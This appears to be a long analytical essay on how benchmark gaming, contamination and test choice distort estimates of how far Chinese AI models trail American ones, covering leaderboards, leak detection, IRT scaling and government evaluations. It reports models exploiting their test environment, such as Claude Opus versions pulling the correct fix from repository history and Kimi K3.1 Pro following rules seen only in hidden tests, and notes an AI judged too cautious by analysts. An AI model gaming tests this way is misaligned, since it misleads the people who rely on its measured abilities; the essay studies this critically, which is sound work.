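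A developer can enter many versions of a model on a leaderboard and publish only the best result. The Arena leaderboard shows users two anonymous answers, asks which is better, and converts the votes into a score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena had let a few companies test versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. In April it advertised an Arena score that put Llama 4 in second place, but the score belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd.

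Singh and colleagues tried the method by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference due only to chance, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If that is a 95 percent interval, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average.

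Some of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had models on the leaderboard. Their experiments are still convincing because the inflation follows from simple statistics. They also found that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Training on more of this data raised a model's win rate on a test similar to Arena from 23.5 to 49.9 percent but helped little on other tests. So in 2025, Arena's practices mostly favored large American companies.

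Generous prompts and computing budgets, which raised V4 Pro's scores so much in the first section, distort a comparison only if the other country's model gets less. On SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark, Epoch AI found that the software around a model matters as much as the model. Too little help can also distort a comparison. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that putting mathematics questions in the standard chat format sharply lowered the scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, which had not yet learned to use that format. Readers usually cannot check any of this. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) found that only 13 percent of 41 evaluation documents reported the computing budget, though this figure is rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

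A model can also find the answers during the test. SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects, and the folder a model receives may contain the project's later history, including the correct fix. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes an audit in which versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus found the fix this way in about 18 to 25 percent of the trials they passed. Filtering the training data would not have prevented this, so a tester has to remove the history and read the record of what the model did.

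### Finding leaked questions

The standard search for leaks compares a benchmark with the training data. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on a small model, indexed every run of five consecutive words in the benchmark questions and looked for the same runs in the model's training documents. It gave more weight to rare runs, since a shared phrase like "what is the value of" is not evidence of a leak. It then checked whether the answer appeared too. For part of the data, it also converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and looked for close matches.

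The word search misses paraphrases and translations, and the search by meaning also returns many problems that only share a topic. But the main difficulty for an outsider is that only the developer has the training data. When a foreign company writes that it removed test questions from that data, the statement is a signal in Jervis's sense, because a careless company could write the same thing.

Outsiders can test the model instead. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60 percent of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and let them continue. A specialized mathematics model in the Qwen2.5 series reproduced the rest of the question exactly 54.6 percent of the time. It also answered 53.6 percent of the questions correctly without seeing them in full. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, reproduced 3.8 percent and correctly answered 2.4 percent. On a set of problems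 published after Qwen2.5, neither model reproduced the rest of any question, and Qwen answered only 2 percent correctly.

The length of the truncated question matters. Given 80 percent of the question, even Llama completed 17.8 percent of MATH-500, presumably because many endings are easy to guess. The result therefore needs the comparisons with another model and with newer questions to be convincing.

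Researchers had raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by training it with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. Wu and colleagues later found that on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. This suggests that the random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorized, not that Qwen was so good at mathematics that almost any training helped. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorization in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or Olmo.

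A model that cannot complete a truncated benchmark question may still have been trained on it. It may be able to reproduce the answer but not the wording, or later training may have made it less likely to recite text. The completion test also doesn't measure how many points training on leaked questions added to the score.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, used a test that leaves less room for guessing. They gave four Chinese base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) several solved examples and one new question from a benchmark. They let the models keep writing after answering, and checked whether they produced other test questions, with correct answers, that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out 96 percent of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including a spelling mistake in the original. DeepSeek's V4-Flash wrote out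 9 percent.

Qin and colleagues then rescored the models on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions counted as wrong | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

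ERNIE falls from first place to last. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, drops from 91 to 17, which surely understates its real ability, since a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. The adjustment also leaves some inflation in the scores, because it ignores near-copies and questions that a model was trained on but doesn't reproduce. The drops in score are therefore better for ranking the four models by how much they depend on leaks than for correcting their scores.

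Grading criteria can leak as well as questions. Terminal-Bench grades models on computer tasks with hidden tests. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026) found that in 23 percent of its attempts, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro referred to rules that existed only in those tests, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the old one. Qin and colleagues repeated part of this work and found possible cases in 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. In one of the weaker cases, the model referred to the vocal ranges that the hidden test required for a four-part chorale, but such ranges also appear in harmony textbooks. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the model following a rule that the edited task contradicted.

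American models have memorized tests too. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models a bug report and the project's name, but no files, and asked which file needed fixing. The best model named the right file 76 percent of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but the best models were right only a little over half the time on bugs from seven other popular projects. The models also did worse on newer bugs from the same projects that SWE-bench uses. In another test, Claude 4 Opus was shown the code just before a bug and wrote at least part of the official fix, word for word, in 31.6 percent of the tasks. Some of those fixes may be short and obvious, and the researchers did not run this test on other projects for comparison.

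OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified but stopped using it in early 2026. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI also audited the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a model that hadn't memorized answers would struggle to score much above 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent. By the time DeepSeek reported 80.6 percent for V4 Pro that April, the benchmark was of little use for ranking the best models.

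### Changing the questions

Evaluators can also give the model a different version of the test and see how far its score drops. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Some models, including Microsoft's Phi models, scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the best models of the time lost little. The comparison is no longer useful for today's leading models because such problems are too easy for them.

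In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code, and rewrote the code near each bug without changing what it did. The bug and the standard for a correct fix stayed the same.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Rewritten tasks solved | Points lost | Share of original score lost |
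|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 24% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 25% |

The three American models' scores fell more on the rewritten tasks than the Chinese model's did. But Gemini was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which probably made its drop larger. DeepSeek's model also took about 100 steps per rewritten task instead of 46, and the extra steps may have made up for lost familiarity. None of the American models was its developer's best.

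Scores might fall because rewriting makes the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues also rewrote 110 bugs that appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.3 percent of each version, or 19 bugs. A one-quarter drop, as on the original benchmark, would have been only about five bugs, so the result suggests that rewriting doesn't make the tasks harder but doesn't settle the question. Renaming caused most of the loss on the original benchmark, and part of that loss may reflect useful knowledge, since a programmer who knows a popular project well is better at fixing it.

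A similar test used DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks Epoch AI describes as written from scratch to limit contamination. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo (2026) changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. When Qin and colleagues repeated the test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. The new requirements may have made some tasks harder, and Qin and colleagues had no unfamiliar tasks with which to check this. They also tested no American model.

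Testers can avoid rewriting problems by using ones that appeared after a model's training data ends, such as those from annual mathematics contests. When given 60 percent of each question, the Qwen2.5 mathematics model completed 20 percent of the questions from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination but none from the 2025 one. However, outsiders usually have to trust the developer about when the training data ends. A new contest may also be harder than the old one, which would lower the score even of a model that hadn't trained on the old problems. With only 30 problems a year, one lucky answer raises the score by more than three percentage points. New problems also often follow old patterns, so training on near-copies can still help.

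A benchmark with both public and private tasks allows a more direct comparison. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* includes private tasks from companies' own code. GPT-5 solved 23.1 percent of the public tasks and 14.9 percent of the private ones. Claude Opus 4.1 fell less, from 22.7 to 17.8 percent, and so led on the private tasks. Private commercial code may be harder to repair, which would lower both scores even if neither model had seen the public tasks. The difference between the two drops is therefore better evidence about gaming than either drop alone, but it is only about three points, and the private set has fewer than 300 tasks.

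Public tasks also become less useful over time. According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Models improved at programming in those months, but the public score alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from that improvement and how much from familiarity with the tasks.

Angulo and colleagues argue that private questions block only one of five kinds of contamination. If a private medical test is based on published case reports, for instance, every model may have been trained on reports that contain the answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares the detection methods and concludes that none covers every type of contamination. An analyst should therefore be more confident when several methods agree, as they do for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500.

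### Whether the rival's scores are inflated more

A 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed-weight models on 17 benchmarks comes closest to measuring how much score inflation differs between the two groups. The best open models were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on eight private benchmarks, but only 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. From mid-2024 onward, the gaps were nearly the same when only Chinese open models were counted. Since the leading closed models are mostly American, this is roughly a comparison between China and the United States.

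The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points. For each threshold, they counted the months between the first closed model to pass it and the first open one. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. They dated each gap to when the open model caught up, then drew a smoothed trend through the roughly 110 gaps they collected. The trend was lowest around R1's release and has risen since.

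This is close to the backward-looking lag but not identical to it. Suppose closed models pass 20 percent in January, 25 percent in March and 30 percent in May, and no open model reaches 20 percent until one scores 31 percent in October.

| Threshold | First closed model | First open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | January | October | 9 months |
| 25% | March | October | 7 months |
| 30% | May | October | 5 months |

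The new open model is about as good as the best closed model was in May, so its backward-looking lag is five months. The average gap in the table is seven months. The method measures how long open models took to reach each level, including the months before the latest release. Measured this way, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 produced a gap of about ten months on one benchmark, although the model was less than ten months behind.

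Some benchmarks had no scores for some important models. The analysts dropped a threshold if a missing model would probably have passed it first and significantly changed the gap. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made most of these judgments, and the analysts sometimes overruled it when they thought it was too cautious.

Open models' measured lag was about four months longer on the private benchmarks than on the public ones. If both groups' scores on public tests were equally inflated, the lags should be similar. The simplest explanation is that gaming of public tests helps open models more, but several other things could have widened the difference.

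Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions away from the developer. Faulty software at those companies can make a model perform worse, which would exaggerate its lag, especially on private tests. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold early by luck. This bias affects the size of the gap, but it explains the difference between public and private tests only if the imbalance is greater on the private ones.

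Some of the "private" tests are only partly private. OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark it funded, and testers sent questions from the ARC-AGI benchmarks to closed models through their developers' services. Either kind of exposure could have raised the closed models' scores and made open models look further behind. The public and private tests also differ in subject, since all three tests that the analysts classified as reasoning were private. Developers themselves reported most of the scores on several public benchmarks, so part of the difference may come from favorable prompts and budgets rather than contamination.

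Most of these problems mean that four months overstates the effect of gaming. But four months could be too low if open developers train more heavily on problems that resemble tests, because that would raise their scores on private tests too. The real lag would then be longer than 8 to 10 months. The analysts suspected this and thought the gap on real work was probably even larger, but they presented it as speculation.

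Chinese companies' incentives make it plausible that their scores are somewhat more inflated than American ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that Chinese open-weight companies focus "slightly more" on benchmark scores than comparable American companies, because they need to look close to the frontier to raise money and win users. It adds that closed models tend to be more useful than open models with similar scores.

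TMTPost's *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”* (roughly, "High scores don't mean it can deliver", 2026) describes new tests by the American company Surge AI that also show a large gap between American and Chinese models. On 60 programming tasks from real companies' code, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 41.7 percent and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, passed 20.6 percent. On a set of medical office tasks, the best American score was 24.7 percent and the best Chinese score was 2 percent.

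TMTPost gives reasons to doubt that the models alone explain these gaps. The medical test came from an American company and covered subjects such as insurance payment, where rules differ between countries. Surge AI tested some older Chinese models when newer ones were available. In the programming test, the American models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used their own developers' software, while most of the Chinese models used a third party's. But Qwen 3.8 Max used Alibaba's own software and still passed only half as many tasks as Claude, so unequal software cannot explain that result. Even so, a large gap on a new test doesn't prove that older scores were inflated, because the new test is harder and many older ones had become too easy to separate the best models.

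Score inflation looks less uniform in studies of individual models than in the 17-benchmark comparison. Qwen2.5 had memorized far more of MATH-500 than Llama had, but when Chen and colleagues rewrote SWE-bench, the score of DeepSeek's model fell less than those of three American models. Qin and colleagues tested four Chinese models and found that the loss from leaked questions ranged from 1.3 to 16.6 points. A single discount for all Chinese models would therefore be too small for Baidu's and too large for Tencent's.

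An analyst who has only public scores for a new Chinese model could reasonably add two to four months to the lag they imply, and widen the range of uncertainty by at least as much. The analyst should then revise that adjustment using evidence about the particular developer. The American models in the comparison need the same tests, because removing inflation from only one country's scores would create an artificial gap.

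## Testing the rival's models directly

A government that can run a rival's model on its own computers can test it on new questions, so it does not have to guess how much gaming has raised the published scores. But it has to choose the tasks, the computing budget and the method of converting results into a gap in months, and each choice can change the estimate.

### Setting up the test

The tester first obtains the model's weights, or parameters. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so it sent no questions to Z.ai or to outside hosting companies. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, had released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its weights were not yet public. The model's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few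 cyber tests, and its overall cyber score is based on a single benchmark.

A model can do badly on a tester's servers for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a wrong setting. CAISI therefore repeats some of the developer's own tests. For GLM-5.2, it ran a version that stores parameters as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. CAISI got the same results as Z.ai on GPQA Diamond and a 2026 mathematics contest. This rules out gross faults, but each question on those tests needs only a single answer, so the check could miss a fault that appears only when a model uses tools over hundreds of steps. Reproducing one of the developer's programming scores would be a stronger check.

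The tester should choose the benchmarks before seeing any results, since a tester can select favorable tests as easily as a developer can. CAISI says it committed to its whole suite in advance when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Publishing a dated list beforehand would let outsiders confirm this.

Some of the tasks should be held out. CAISI built PortBench for this purpose and has not published it. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version behaves like the old one.

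Every model also needs the same tools and budget. CAISI gives each model the same simple agent software, in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. It limits the budget in weighted tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Output tokens count in full, distinct input tokens count at 23 percent, and total input, including everything the model rereads, counts at another 2 percent. An agent that writes 250,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct ones, or 7 million input tokens with rereading, uses 250,000 + 92,000 + 140,000 = 482,000 weighted tokens. The limit per task is 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified and a million on PortBench.

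### One scale for models and tasks

The tester now has a table of successes and failures, often with gaps where a model skipped a test. Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method, developed for exams, that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, on one scale. CAISI treats models as the students and tasks as the questions. If model *i* has ability θ<sub>i</sub> and task *j* has difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, the probability that the model solves the task is

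*p*<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table. It gives each domain, such as mathematics or cyber, equal weight in the fit, so a domain with many tasks doesn't count for more than the others.

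The formula is easier to use in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that a model solves a task are e<sup>θ − δ</sup>. If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports abilities in points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds, as in chess ratings.

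GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10<sup>460/400</sup> ≈ 14). If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80 percent of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are then about 0.28 to 1, so it solves the task about 22 percent of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio of their odds is probably between 11 and 18.

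None of the benchmark averages shows a fourteenfold gap in odds, except perhaps one mathematics contest on which GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. The largest of the other gaps is about fivefold, on a set of hacking challenges. Averaging is part of the reason, because it shrinks the gap more when a benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves three tasks 99, 80 and 10 percent of the time. With one-fourteenth of the odds, V4 Pro would solve them about 88, 22 and 1 percent of the time. The averages are 63 and 37 percent, a threefold difference in odds.

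IRT can also compare models that took different tests. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the tasks within a set are equally difficult. Model A solves 60 percent of a hard set, and model B solves 80 percent of an easy set. Model C takes both, solving 50 percent of the hard set and 90 percent of the easy one. A's odds of solving a hard task are 1.5 times C's, and B's odds of solving an easy task are 4/9 of C's. So A's odds on any task are about 3.4 times B's, although B has the higher percentage.

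CAISI uses the simplest version of the method, which assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a version that drops this assumption. Epoch AI's index estimates a slope for each benchmark as well as a difficulty:

expected score = σ(α<sub>b</sub>[*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>]),

where *C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>b</sub> the benchmark's difficulty and α<sub>b</sub> its slope. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on this index, but a model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A few percentage points on WeirdML therefore represent a larger difference in ability. CAISI has an advantage of its own, since it fits its scale to tests that it ran under controlled conditions, while Epoch AI combines benchmark results from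 many sources.

Both versions assume that a single ability explains performance on every task and that, once ability and difficulty are known, success on one task doesn't help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, a 2026 paper that recommends IRT, warns that this independence assumption is doubtful for some AI benchmarks. For example, CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified has 489 tasks from only 12 software projects, so a model that handles one project's code well will succeed on many tasks together. Margins of error calculated as if the 489 results were independent are too narrow.

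Another weakness is that CAISI fitted its scale to only 35 models, many of them from the same few developers. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models produced unstable rankings.

### From points to months

CAISI gets its eight-month lag for V4 Pro from the age of GPT-5, an August 2025 model at about the same level. It also fits a straight line to each country's frontier models (those that beat every earlier model from that country) and compares the two lines.

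If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American score rose by 460 points in about eight and a half months, or 54 points a month. At that pace, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals only about half a month of progress, so most of the uncertainty about the lag must come from other sources, such as the choice of tests.

Progress was also uneven. Opus 4.6 scored 999 points in February 2026. If it was then close to the American frontier, the frontier gained about 200 points in the six months after GPT-5 and about 260 in the next two and a half months. A Chinese model 260 points behind GPT-5.5 would have been two and a half months behind, while one 460 points behind would have been more than eight months behind. A modest error in points can therefore become a large error in months if it covers a period when the frontier advanced slowly.

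### What CAISI and UK AISI found

CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. It scored 93 percent on one mathematics contest, slightly above GPT-5's 92. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40 percent to GPT-5's 73.5.

V4 Pro showed a similar pattern in May 2026. It trailed GPT-5.5 by at most 3 points on all three mathematics contests, but by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles and by 39 on the hacking challenges. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the rest with IRT. Every model in the comparison scored at least 90 percent in mathematics, which left little room for a gap.

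In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's programming ability lay between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released only two months before GLM-5.2, and that of Opus 4.8. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, while the still older Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent.

China's estimated lag shrank from eight months to six between April and June, but GLM-5.2 scored within about 2 points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight CAISI benchmarks used for both. It was clearly ahead only on the hacking challenges. CAISI's July suite also left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, and added a test of writing software attacks. Some of the two-month improvement may have come from these changes.

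CAISI also fitted a separate scale for cyber ability, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, putting it only four months behind. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found the same gap using different tasks. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short exercises, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

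GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro both did worse in long simulated attacks. UK AISI gave the models ten tries at a 32-step network attack, later also given to Kimi K3, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put its lag at nearly seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even at release. V4 Pro's lag on this attack was therefore more than seven months, although UK AISI's headline range is four to seven.

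UK AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. An attacker needs both, so the simulations may still better indicate what a model could do unaided. The short exercises are a better guide to how much it could help a skilled human, who can supply the plan.

UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. UK AISI warned that this narrowing did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

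### Whether the held-out test exposed gaming

V4 Pro looked level with the best American models on the tests that DeepSeek reported, but behind them on several it did not report. This pattern and the longer lags on private benchmarks in the 17-benchmark comparison seem to suggest that Chinese scores are more inflated than American ones. We can check this with CAISI's figures, because CAISI ran the same models on a public programming test, SWE-bench Verified, and a held-out one, PortBench.

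V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench but by only 7 on the public test, SWE-bench Verified. Percentage-point differences can exaggerate or hide gaps depending on where the scores fall, so it is better to compare log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the scale IRT uses. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5's 81 percent converts to 1.45 and V4 Pro's 74 percent to 1.05, a gap of 0.40. On PortBench the gap is 1.51. If gaming had raised V4 Pro's public score and nothing else differed between the tests, the gap would be wider on PortBench, as it is here.

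But the gap also widened for American models. The table adds figures from CAISI's July report. A negative gap means the model beat GPT-5.5.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) | Gap to GPT-5.5, public | Gap to GPT-5.5, held-out | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 81% | 78% | – | – | – |
| Mythos Preview (US) | 90% | 80% | −0.70 | −0.13 | 0.6 |
| Opus 4.6 (US) | 79% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.7 |
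| V4 Pro (China) | 74% | 44% | 0.40 | 1.51 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (US) | 73% | 41% | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 75% | 42% | 0.34 | 1.60 | 1.3 |
| Opus 4.8 (US) | 87% | 61% | −0.46 | 0.83 | 1.3 |

V4 Pro's gap with GPT-5.5 widened slightly less than those of GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.8. These two tests therefore do not show that V4 Pro's public score is more inflated than an American model's. Every other model in the table lost ground to GPT-5.5 on PortBench, so GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at rewriting programs. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified may also have narrowed the differences between the best models' scores.

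The check is too crude to rule out that gaming raised V4 Pro's scores. PortBench gives partial credit for the share of hidden tests a model's program passes, so treating its score as a probability of success is only an approximation. The benchmarks also have so few tasks that luck can noticeably affect the scores. Given CAISI's margins of error, gaming could have added about ten points more to V4 Pro's SWE-bench score than to Opus 4.8's.

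Another comparison points toward gaming. CAISI rated V4 Pro about level with GPT-5 overall, but V4 Pro scored higher on all four public benchmarks for which CAISI has published results for both models. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro scored 74 percent, while GPT-5 scored 63 percent in CAISI's earlier report on Kimi K2 Thinking. V4 Pro must therefore have done worse on other tests, two of which were held out. However, CAISI may have changed its settings between the reports, which could have raised the newer scores.

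Exam researchers have a test for this kind of bias, called differential item functioning. It checks whether people of equal ability from two groups are equally likely to answer a particular question correctly. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies it to an AI safety benchmark, comparing closed-weight models with open-weight ones. An agency with CAISI's data could use it to check whether Chinese models solve public tasks more often than American models of equal ability. The agency would have to estimate ability from held-out tasks alone, because including the public ones would let gaming raise the ability estimates, which would partly hide the gaming.

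### Why published lags differ

The choice of tests can matter more than any other part of the procedure. Epoch AI (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models on its index from January to May. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the full results of a cyber version of that measurement, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarized in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures, from December 3. The table lists them alongside those of the two government institutes.

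| Source | What it measured | Model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five domains | V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Four domains | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2; V4 Pro | 4; 5 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2; V4 Pro | Nearly 7; more than 7 |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General index | Best open-weight model each day | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
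| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General comparison | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

Part of the gap between Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight comes from how the two groups define catching up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the leading closed-weight model was not significantly better. To test for significance, it repeatedly resamples its benchmark results at random and refits the index. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of these trials, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up.

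Under this rule, noisier data shorten the measured lag because they make it harder to show that one model is significantly better than another. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. CAISI matches models by their best estimates, so six months is the fairer comparison with its figure of eight months.

Epoch AI also averages the lag over every day, including the weeks when nobody had released anything better than an aging open-weight model. CAISI measures the lag around the time of release, when it is shortest. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release, so using the same dates as well as the same rule might not bring the two groups' estimates any closer.

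The remaining difference probably comes mostly from the tests. Epoch AI says its figure may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed-weight developers don't release all their best models.

Dates also explain some of the apparent widening of the cyber gap, from the four months that UK AISI found on its short tasks in July to six to seven months in October. Mantell and Stewart count back from October, but GLM-5.3 was out by August 21, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed it. Its lag at release was therefore at least two months shorter, which would make it about four or five months or less.

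An American open-weight model can trail the closed-weight frontier by more than a Chinese one does, so the figures for open-weight models don't measure China's lag alone, either. On the day Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

CAISI's results are better evidence of the gap at one time than of how the gap is changing. Its May chart shows China falling further behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, shows a roughly constant gap. The article also suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Whatever CAISI's motives, its eight-month figure is fairly easy to examine because it published its scores and formula. But its finding that the gap is widening depends on comparing models across several generations of tests.

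Cloutier and colleagues argue that a single set of benchmarks cannot do this well, because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Item response theory (IRT) can link old and new tests through models that took both, but only if those models are numerous and varied enough. Costa examined how scores on an old version of a benchmark translate into scores on a new one. Detecting a 10 percent stretch in the scale would take about 23 to 31 models tested on both versions, but the two comparisons Costa studied had seven and six. An undetected stretch in a newer test will make the gap between two countries seem to grow even when nothing has changed.

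### Weak elicitation and switched-off safeguards

CAISI gives every model the same software, but that software may suit some models better than others. UK AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The prompt can also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

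On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro scored almost 7 points lower in CAISI's tests than in DeepSeek's report, while Opus 4.6 scored almost 2 points lower. In log-odds, V4 Pro dropped about 0.27 more than Opus 4.6, which equals 47 points on CAISI's scale. If that difference held on every test, better elicitation would shorten V4 Pro's lag by a little under a month at the average pace of American progress. The true effect could be twice that, because averaging can obscure differences between tasks. Weak elicitation could therefore explain one or two months of the eight-month lag, though DeepSeek may also have chosen settings that favored its own model.

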